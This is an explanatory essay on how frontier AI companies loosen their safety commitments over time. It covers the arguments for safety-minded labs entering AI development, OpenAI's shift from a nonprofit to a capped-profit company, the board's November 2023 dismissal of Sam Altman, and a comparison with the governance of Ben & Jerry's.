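# Drift in AI developers' safety commitments after they reach the frontier

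## The case for a careful developer to enter, and what drift does to it

Drift is the loosening of an AI developer's safety commitments after it has entered the field, when that loosening depends more on how burdensome the commitments are to keep than on new evidence about risk. A safety commitment is a public promise, rule or legal arrangement by which a developer limits what it will do for the sake of safety. Discussion of drift mostly concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk's xAI.

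Companies in every industry loosen their promises, but it matters more than usual when some AI developers do, because of how they justified their existence. Their founders and backers believed that advanced AI might be extremely dangerous, and set out to build it anyway because they thought it was better to have a careful developer at the frontier than to leave the frontier to careless ones. A developer that stops being careful loses most of that justification.

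### The entry argument

The claim that a safety-minded group should build frontier AI because others will build it anyway, and less carefully, is the entry argument. Set out as premises, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Other people will build frontier AI whether or not the careful group takes part.
2. How well this turns out depends partly on who builds it.
3. A careful developer at the frontier can do useful things that are hard to do from anywhere else: safety research on the strongest models, setting norms that rivals copy, informing policy with first-hand evidence.
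4. These benefits outweigh the harm that one more competitor does by speeding everybody up.

Conclusion: the careful group should enter.

Anthropic makes the case for entering in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The document describes Anthropic's position as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground".

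Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the reasoning behind the bet, most of which concerns the third premise. The company argued that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, so researchers without such systems could make little progress on them. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is "debate", in which models argue against each other so that a human can judge their answers more easily. Researchers also need to see how safety properties change as models grow, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models. Anthropic believed that renting access to another developer's model would not be enough, because work on a model's internals and training requires having the model in-house.

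Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty with the fourth premise, that research aimed at safety can still hasten the release of dangerous technology, and called it a difficult trade-off. Its answer was to show restraint. It generally did not publish research that makes models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began to release Claude only once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. It also planned to make "externally legible commitments" to go past a certain level of capability only if safety standards could be met, and to let an outside organisation evaluate its models. The argument depends heavily on these promises, because without them a reader has little reason to think that the new competitor will do less harm than any other.

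Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, is the most forceful defender of the first premise. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that too many of the players in AI do not want to slow down at all. Some don't believe in the risks, and some may not care. He therefore rejected the common picture of AI as a race in which everyone would like to slow down but nobody dares to go first. If that picture were right, joining the race would be like littering, which leaves the world worse off if everyone who thinks as you do does it. Karnofsky expects that Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it withdrew, and that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies.

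Karnofsky also described three ways in which a frontier company can reduce risk. It can develop safety measures that take so few resources that competitors will adopt them. It can attract talented people by being responsible, which puts pressure on rivals to become more responsible. And it can tell the public what the strongest models can do. All three depend on the company staying competitive, which is why he stresses keeping the "safety tax", the competitive disadvantage of being careful, very small.

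Karnofsky has a conflict of interest. His wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours noted that this gives him a large financial stake in the company. No one can check his estimate of what would happen if the worried people withdrew, because they haven't withdrawn. He concedes that safety-minded people who work on capabilities make AI progress somewhat faster, and that all else being equal he would like it to be slower.

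The philosopher Joe Carlsmith weighed the same considerations before he moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025, and he was less sure of his conclusion. In Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he judged the company net positive in expectation, mainly because frontier companies are unusually well placed to do certain good and important things and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. The value of those things seemed to him to outweigh Anthropic's marginal part in worsening the race and speeding up AI. But he did not think Anthropic "at all immune" from the race incentives that act on its competitors, and he thought a time might come when it should drop out.

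### Why it matters who acts

There is a well-known reason to distrust anyone who takes a dangerous step alone for the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group of well-meaning people, each of whom could launch a project without the others' consent. Each acts if their own estimate of the project's value is above zero. The estimates contain random errors, so the most optimistic person decides for everybody. If each person has a probability *p* of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one of *N* people goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the project's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person would wrongly launch it about 16% of the time, and at least one of four people would do so about half the time.

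Bostrom and colleagues assume that the project is worth the same whoever undertakes it, and the second premise of the entry argument contradicts this. A proponent can add that once several companies are building frontier AI, the unilateralist's curse has already taken effect, so a newcomer's decision no longer determines whether the technology gets built, only how.

This is a fair reply, but the same arithmetic then applies to each prospective founder's estimate of how careful their own company will be, and for how long. The founders who go ahead will tend to be those with the most generous estimates, even if none of them is greedy or dishonest. The remedy in the original model is for each person to require more than a barely positive estimate before acting. In one version, each member of a group of four should act only if their estimate is above 1. The equivalent for a founder would be to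 lower their confidence that they will stay careful.

### The premise that the argument leaves out

The list above uses "a careful developer" as if it were the same developer throughout. Founders make the entry argument when the company is small and its models are weak. The decisions that matter most come years later, when the models may be dangerous and the company may employ thousands of people and owe its investors a return. The argument therefore rests on the unstated premise that the company making those decisions will still be the careful developer that entered.

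In the worst of Anthropic's own scenarios, making advanced AI safe is essentially impossible. Anthropic said its role would then be to prove this and sound the alarm so that the world could stop. That is also when the company would have the most to lose by speaking up. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, the researcher Andy Matuschak found it unpersuasive. He objected that it contains almost nothing about incentives, although founders, funders, employees and the organisation itself will all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". If the claim is that they will resist, he wanted to see an argument for it.

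The harms and benefits of entry also come at different times. The extra competition begins as soon as the new company raises money and hires researchers. Some of the benefits also come early, and later drift does not undo them. Published safety research stays published, and a rival that has copied a cheap safeguard can keep it. The benefit most at risk comes later, when the developer has a dangerous model and needs to show restraint. If it has lost its caution by then, its entry has added another ordinary competitor to the race, which the fourth premise was supposed to rule out.

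### What the promises consist of

Founders who foresaw this problem tried to bind their successors, and they did it mainly with three instruments.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. OpenAI began as one, partly so that no duty to make money would constrain its founders. Enforcement is the weak point, because typically only the directors themselves and the state's attorney general can sue when directors neglect the purpose, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025).

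Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, which means it is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. This protects directors who choose safety over profit, but does much less to compel them to do so. Delaware courts will not second-guess a balance that directors struck with care and without conflicts of interest, and members of the public have no right to sue over it. The *Amoral Drift* chapter notes that some scholars consider the form nearly redundant because directors of ordinary companies already have much the same freedom.

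A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and for what it does when it finds them. It is based on if-then commitments, which require specified safeguards if a model proves able to do a specified dangerous thing. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, recommended such commitments as a way to prepare for risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes an earlier form of the policy that defined levels of capability and the protections that would keep risk acceptable at each level. It also included a pause commitment, a promise to stop if the required safeguards were not ready. But Anthropic (2026) itself calls the policy a "voluntary framework", and the company can change it because it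 writes the rules itself.

### Telling drift from its neighbours

The word "drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who described an "amoral drift" in companies with publicly traded shares. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a clean company and run it more profitably by polluting. Each small shareholder may dislike the pollution, but knows that one vote will not decide the matter, and so takes the money. Directors who want to keep their jobs expect such a bid and pollute first, so the company can change its conduct without anyone changing their values.

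Suppose an AI developer promises to release no model until an outside laboratory has spent two months testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. If a rival releases a stronger model two years later, and the company then cuts the test to one week and hands it to its own staff, its commitment has drifted. If it instead kept the rule but quietly released an untested model, that would be an open breach, which is easier to recognise because the promise is still there to compare with the conduct. If it found that the outside test missed half of the dangerous answers and replaced it with a better one, that would be revision, which is a change that new evidence justifies or that achieves the same protection in a better way. A company whose founders never meant the promise, and made it to attract idealistic recruits, has not drifted either.

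Three tests help to sort real cases.

- Did people rely on the commitment at entry? A promise matters most to the entry argument if founders, donors or early staff cited it as a reason to build or fund the company.
- Did the developer later loosen it? This means comparing the old text with the new, and asking whether something of equal strength replaced what went.
- Did the loosening follow cost or evidence?

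The last is the hard one, because the two often arrive together. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, it presented the new policy as the result of two years' experience. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported an executive's explanation that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In the revised policy, Anthropic similarly warned that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is the argument for entering, now used to loosen a promise that had helped to make entry look safe. Careless rivals were the original reason to enter, so their existence is hardly new information. A developer could answer that it had expected rivals or governments to follow its example, and that their failure to do so is new information. That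 may be right, but it is evidence about what a pause would achieve and does not show that the models are any less dangerous.

Knowing a developer's motives would settle many of these cases, but outsiders can seldom see them. The *Amoral Drift* chapter asks whether OpenAI's founders were ever really committed to safe development and concludes that there may be no easy answer. Insiders may not see motives much more clearly. In the discussion under Carlsmith's post, an Anthropic employee who holds shares in the company said he had hardly ever thought about their value when arguing for commercially costly measures. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. Carlsmith also accepted shares, at least for the time being, and acknowledged the conflict of interest. The tests therefore have to rely on public evidence: the wording before and after a change,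 the timing, the reasons the company gave, and what replaced whatever it removed. For someone who funded a company because of its promises, it makes little practical difference whether the founders changed or never meant what they said.

### Four routes

Drift can happen in several ways. Commercial pressure makes each safeguard more expensive as rivals release faster and customers can switch to them. New investors expect a return and set terms that the founders did not need to accept when the company was small. Leadership turnover replaces the people who made the promises with people who inherited them. Restructuring changes the company's legal form in a way that weakens or removes a duty that bound its directors.

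These routes reinforce one another, and the *Amoral Drift* chapter argues that founders have been guarding against the wrong one. OpenAI and Anthropic both designed their boards to resist ordinary shareholders. But a young AI company doesn't have enough cash for everything it needs, so it pays scarce engineers, and sometimes the supplier of its computing power, partly in shares. This creates what the chapter calls superstakeholders, employees or suppliers who hold large equity stakes and whom the company cannot do without. An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a cautious decision can complain or sell, whereas engineers can resign together and a supplier can cut off the company's computing power. The chapter predicts that both companies will drift for this reason, regardless of their charters. This prediction is based largely on a single episode at OpenAI, and the chapter acknowledges that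 its account of what happened inside the company is speculation.

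## OpenAI's founding promises and its capped-profit company, 2015–2019

OpenAI began with an argument for entering AI development, which Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed to Elon Musk in May 2015. Altman wrote that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and he thought that, if so, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the best-known AI laboratory, a year earlier. Altman and Musk later founded OpenAI with Greg Brockman, formerly the chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher at Google. In *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, the judge treated it as undisputed that the founders had all reached Altman's conclusion.

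OpenAI's founders worried at least as much about a single company owning the technology as about careless rivals, which were the main concern in Anthropic's case for entry several years later. Most of the founders' early promises therefore concern who would own the work and who could see it, and few concern testing models or holding them back.

### The promises of 2015

In its certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware in December 2015, OpenAI promised that its technology would benefit the public and that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". It was not organized for anyone's private gain, could not issue shares, and irrevocably dedicated its property to its charitable purposes. The certificate is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity regulator.

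Three days later OpenAI (2015) announced its founding. It aimed to build value "for everyone rather than shareholders", would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and would share any patents. Its backers had committed $1 billion.

OpenAI qualified its promises of openness with "seek to" and "when applicable", which let it decide what to release. The press release, which *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced that day, also said that OpenAI wanted AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely", so most people today will read a less guarded promise than the original.

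One early plan was much more specific about safety. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI (2024) later published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. No section heading in the bylaws that OpenAI filed in California mentions such a rule.

### Why donations were not enough

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk urged them to announce $1 billion instead and offered to cover whatever others did not give. According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

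In 2017 the founders learned that they would need much more money. While training a program to play the video game Dota 2, they found that progress came mainly from running bigger experiments, which required more chips. Their goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the work people do. That July, Sutskever estimated that building AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware, but even a tenth of that was far more than OpenAI ever raised in donations.

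The founders then discussed a for-profit company and fell out over who would run it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him in September 2017 that they feared he would keep absolute control as the company approached AGI, "despite current intent to the contrary". They were worried about drift in a founder's intentions rather than a company's. In the same letter they admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions, and that this was why they had not objected to his terms sooner.

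Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. But in private notes from November, Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers presented these notes as evidence of deceit. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) published longer extracts and argued that Brockman and Sutskever had considered a commitment Musk demanded and declined to make it because they might not be able to keep it. On either account, two of the four founders already preferred a for-profit form sixteen months before OpenAI announced one. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), a jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late,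 without ruling on their merits.

Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, and left the board in February 2018 when the others refused. He kept paying the office rent, but that December he told them OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

When the founders gave up the pure nonprofit, they had new information about the price of computing but not about the danger of AI. Whether the change counts as drift depends on whether they replaced the pure nonprofit with something equally strong. They tried to do so with a charter and a cap on profits.

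### The Charter's promise to stop competing

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It also restated the argument for entering the field: it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

The Charter's most unusual promise is the stop-and-assist clause. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

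This promise directly answers the objection that one more competitor speeds everybody up. If OpenAI kept the promise, it would leave the race at the point where racing is most dangerous. But OpenAI named nobody to judge whether the conditions had been met. If a rival announced that it expected to build AGI within eighteen months, an OpenAI executive who wanted to keep competing could reply, perhaps sincerely, that the rival's real chances were 40% or that its safety work was poor. The promise also doesn't cover careless rivals, which are the kind the entry argument is supposed to be about. OpenAI would be free to race a reckless company to the end, even if that company got close to AGI first.

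OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as evidence that the company's structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome. When OpenAI set out to restructure, the open letter *Not For Private Gain* listed the clause among the safeguards at stake. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires the company to keep publishing the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. But the clause is missing from the new principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026). The company has not formally withdrawn the clause, and outsiders can no longer tell whether it would honour it.

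### How the capped-profit company worked

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company, in which investors' returns had a limit and the excess belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise the money while still serving its mission. The arrangement had five parts:

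1. The nonprofit stayed on top. Its board controlled OpenAI LP, the for-profit subsidiary, whose first duty was to the Charter.
2. Investors and employees held stakes in the subsidiary. They all signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if this cost them their whole stake.
3. Each investor negotiated a cap in advance. In the first round it was 100 times the money invested, and OpenAI expected lower multiples later.
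4. Any return above the cap went to the nonprofit.
5. Commercial licences excluded AGI. Microsoft, which soon became the main investor, had rights only to "pre-AGI" technology, and the board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, according to the press article *Non-profit motives*.

Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

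Suppose an investor put $10 million into the first round and the stake eventually returned $3 billion. The cap is 100 × $10 million = $1 billion, so the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. If the stake instead returned $500 million, 50 times the investment, the investor would keep all of it and the nonprofit would get nothing.

The cap for the company as a whole was "north of $250 billion", according to the court's order. Holders of capped stakes had to receive that much before the nonprofit shared in what remained. OpenAI lowered the multiple for later investors, as it had said it would. Microsoft's return on the $1 billion it invested in July 2019 was capped at $20 billion, and its returns on its 2021 and 2023 investments were capped at six times the money. But the 2023 cap was to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have doubled it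 in about four years. OpenAI dropped the capped-profit form when it became a public benefit corporation in 2025.

### The retreat from openness

With its investment, Microsoft received an exclusive licence to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which the model could not be open source. Four months earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would focus exclusively on new AI technologies and not on commercial products. A draft of the announcement that Altman sent to Musk had made an exception for "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing", but OpenAI left it out of the published version.

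When Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, heard about OpenAI's commercial plans in March 2018, he wondered whether its big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

OpenAI had safety reasons for sharing less before the Microsoft deal. In January 2016, three weeks after the launch, someone warned Musk by email that open-sourcing AI might make the world less safe. Sutskever partly agreed. He wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind, so it would make sense to become less open as AGI approached. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI has since used the exchange to argue that its mission never implied open-sourcing AGI.

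In the same email, Sutskever also said that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Researchers who joined OpenAI for its openness were therefore relying on a policy that its research director already expected to loosen. As late as August 2017, OpenAI told California's regulator that it wanted to "openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". It did later warn in its Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

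OpenAI's handling of its language models fits both explanations. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared malicious uses. It then released larger versions in stages, and the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. This is close to a textbook case of revising a precaution in response to evidence. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both safety and competition.

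Safety is a good reason to keep a dangerous model private, but it doesn't explain a contract that forbade OpenAI to open-source a model for a year while Microsoft sold it, because the ban applied even if the model was harmless. OpenAI first retreated from openness because of an honest change of mind, then went further than safety required for commercial reasons. The retreat was therefore partly drift, though the world may be no less safe for it if Sutskever was right about the dangers of publishing.

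### How much the cap restrained OpenAI

The best argument for the capped-profit company is that the alternatives were worse. Donations could not pay for the research. Tesla, another option, owed a duty to its own shareholders, and an ordinary company would have had no charity above its investors. In the draft announcement, OpenAI said it had considered becoming a for-profit but feared this would mean giving up its mission. The structure it chose brought in the money and left the board in charge. Altman told Musk in 2022 that the board could even cancel all equity if safety required it.

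OpenAI also argued that the cap improved incentives, because a company with limited returns has less reason to risk a catastrophic deployment in pursuit of profit. This is true when returns are near the cap. Suppose a careful release would make the earlier investor's $10 million stake worth $1 billion, while a rushed one has an even chance of making it worth $3 billion or nothing. An ordinary shareholder would expect $1.5 billion from rushing and would favour it. The capped investor can receive at most $1 billion, so they would expect only $500 million from rushing and would prefer the careful release.

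The effect disappears when the stake is worth far less than the cap. If the careful release would make the stake worth $200 million, and the rushed one has an even chance of making it worth $1 billion, the capped investor wants to rush just as an ordinary shareholder would. With caps of 100 times their investment, or even six times, investors could expect to spend years far below the cap.

The new structure also gave many more people a reason to want growth. OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary. Microsoft became its largest investor and exclusive cloud provider, which fits the *Amoral Drift* chapter's description of a superstakeholder. Sutskever and Brockman had found in 2017 that even the prospect of shares could affect their judgement. Brockman's stake was worth almost $30 billion by May 2026, according to his testimony,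 reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

The cap was therefore a generous promise about how to divide enormous profits, but it did little to restrain a company that was still trying to make them. In the meantime, the mission depended on the nonprofit's board, and on whether its directors could overrule staff and a supplier that OpenAI could not do without. The directors tested this in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman.

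## OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, November 2023

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, Brockman (the board's chair) and Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They held no shares in OpenAI, and no investor could vote them out.

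### The five days

At noon on 17 November, on a video call without Brockman, the other directors told Altman that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. OpenAI (2023) announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors in their work. They gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company in protest.

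*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), uses press reports to reconstruct what happened next. Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit subsidiary, had only a few minutes' warning. It publicly supported OpenAI and Murati but privately pressed for Altman's return, as did the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

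On 19 November the board replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. The board told employees that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at the company. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman three days earlier and now said publicly that he regretted it.

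The employees had a lot of money at stake. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and were considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. After Altman returned, Thrive bought shares from employees in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that within 24 hours of the dismissal Microsoft had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman and OpenAI's staff. The American Bazaar reported that Microsoft estimated it could cost nearly $25 billion to bring over Altman, his leadership team and many of the staff while matching their pay and shares. That would have been about $32 million per person even if all 770 employees had joined.

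The board agreed on 21 November to take Altman back, and announced it the next day. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the new board. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

### Why the directors did it

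Press reports at the time described a struggle between people who wanted to sell AI products quickly and people who feared what the technology might do. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the new board, instead attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman, according to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024. The firm found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

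OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale separated questions of trust from questions of safety. The firm's client was also a committee of the board that took over after the crisis. However, WilmerHale interviewed members of the old board and concluded that their public statement was accurate, which it is unlikely to have done if it only wanted to please Altman.

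In 2026, witnesses in Musk's lawsuit gave some of the examples that the board had left out. CBS News reported that Toner described "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause", involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, according to live coverage by Robertson and Lopatto (2026). According to a press account of the trial, *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Altman had also lied to another director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's safety policy.

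The testimony most relevant to safety came from Murati. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip its planned review by an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

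After this testimony, it seems less likely that the directors acted on a single secret safety scare, but WilmerHale's clean division between trust and safety is also harder to accept. The board was supposed to ensure that OpenAI developed AI safely, and it depended on management for most of what it knew. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the structure could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and that she had come to doubt the board's oversight just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. If a chief executive misreports whether a model needs a safety review, directors have a problem with both his honesty and safety.

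Murati did not establish that the directors had this incident in mind when they voted, and she now runs a competitor. The jury never ruled on who told the truth. Fried and Reiter think safety was probably part of the motive but allow that the directors may simply have disliked Altman.

### How amoral drift works

Hart and Zingales base their theory of amoral drift on the observation that shareholders act on their conscience only as far as they feel responsible for the outcome.

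Suppose a company has 10,000 shareholders with 100 shares each. A bidder offers $10 a share above the market price because it plans to save money by dumping the company's waste in a river. Each shareholder would gain $1,000 by selling but would pay $5,000 to keep the river clean, so anyone who could decide the outcome alone would refuse. But if each shareholder has only a one in a thousand chance of deciding the outcome, refusing is worth $5 to them (a thousandth of $5,000), and it costs them $1,000 if the bid succeeds anyway. So they all sell. Together they gain $10 million and lose a clean river for which they would have paid $50 million.

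Directors who foresee such a bid start dumping the waste themselves. Hart and Zingales add that many directors wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximise the value of the shares, and so may dump the waste even without a bidder.

Hart and Zingales proposed several defences that all take power away from shareholders. A founder can write clean conduct into the company's charter, issue shares with unequal votes, or install an entrenched board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI had come close to the last of these, since its directors chose their own successors and nobody could buy control of the nonprofit with a takeover bid. If dispersed shareholders were the main danger, OpenAI should have been about as safe from drift as a company can be.

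### Employees and a supplier with shares

According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s chapter, this protection failed because it did nothing about OpenAI's superstakeholders, its employees and Microsoft.

Employees who own valuable shares may favour risks that employees living on a salary would oppose. Someone who lives on a salary usually prefers a cautious employer, because they lose their job if the company fails and gain little if it does extremely well. Someone with valuable shares gains a great deal from success, and a skilled AI engineer can easily find another job after a failure. Microsoft also had a stake in OpenAI's growth, and Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

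Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. GeekWire reported Nadella's testimony that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and so had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI". This might have given the board bargaining power, but once Altman and most of the staff were ready to move to Microsoft, Nadella no longer needed the board's cooperation to keep the people Microsoft depended on.

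The chapter also suggests that the nonprofit form made the directors' position worse. They were far from the company's daily work and had no shareholders to warn them, so they may have misjudged how employees and Microsoft would react. WilmerHale's finding that the directors did not expect to destabilise the company supports this.

The evidence that shares motivated the employees is weaker. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury she had signed the letter because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Murati had serious complaints about Altman but still worked for his return. In June 2026 she said OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without him, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of her remarks at a Bloomberg conference. It was Sutskever who first approached Toner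 with concerns about Altman, although he too had a large stake, which he valued at about $7 billion in 2026, according to ABC7 News.

The employees' power is much easier to establish than their motives. A mass resignation would have endangered OpenAI just as much if everyone who signed the letter had acted out of loyalty or fear that the company would collapse. Owning shares may have made employees more likely to resign, but the board would have been vulnerable even if they had owned none.

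This limits how much the chapter's proposed remedies could help. One is to pay staff in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals over three years. But someone would have to measure safety, and if the board did, employees' pay would depend on a body whose own commitment to safety may drift. Some dangers may also take more than three years to appear. Another remedy is to pay engineers with money raised from bonds that the company need not repay if it keeps to its social aims. Few investors would buy such bonds, and OpenAI needed billions of dollars.

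### Fried and Reiter's guardians who do too much

The *Harvard Law Review*'s chapter makes the common criticism that mission-minded directors are likely to give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter think such directors can also do too much. They call them "guardians", people who choose their own successors and can overrule investors for the sake of a mission. Guardians answer to nobody else and have no financial incentive to pursue the mission well. Fried and Reiter warn of "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted.

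Fried and Reiter know of only one earlier company with guardians of this kind, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an eleven-member board on which nine directors chose one another. These nine could protect the company's social mission and brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled operations and finance. For about twenty years the two sides settled their disputes in private. By the board's account, it persuaded Unilever to keep open a Vermont factory that the chief executive had proposed to close.

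In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board had the company announce that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The directors objected to sales in the territories that Israel captured in 1967. Zinger had little choice about those sales, because Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers because of their location. At least half a dozen American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. Unilever settled in June 2022 by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories for as long as he wishes.

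The directors sued Unilever twice. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands, and Ben & Jerry's new parent imposed a term limit that removed the chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the new parent's code of conduct, and former directors are challenging the changes in court.

In both companies, the guardians acted suddenly on a matter of principle, their opponents had more practical power than the guardians had expected, and most of the guardians lost their seats. But OpenAI fits the double-trouble pattern only loosely.

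OpenAI's investors were badly frightened but lost little. Three months later, the company was worth nearly three times as much as it had been a year earlier. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but even its losses are hard to measure because it also published disappointing results then.

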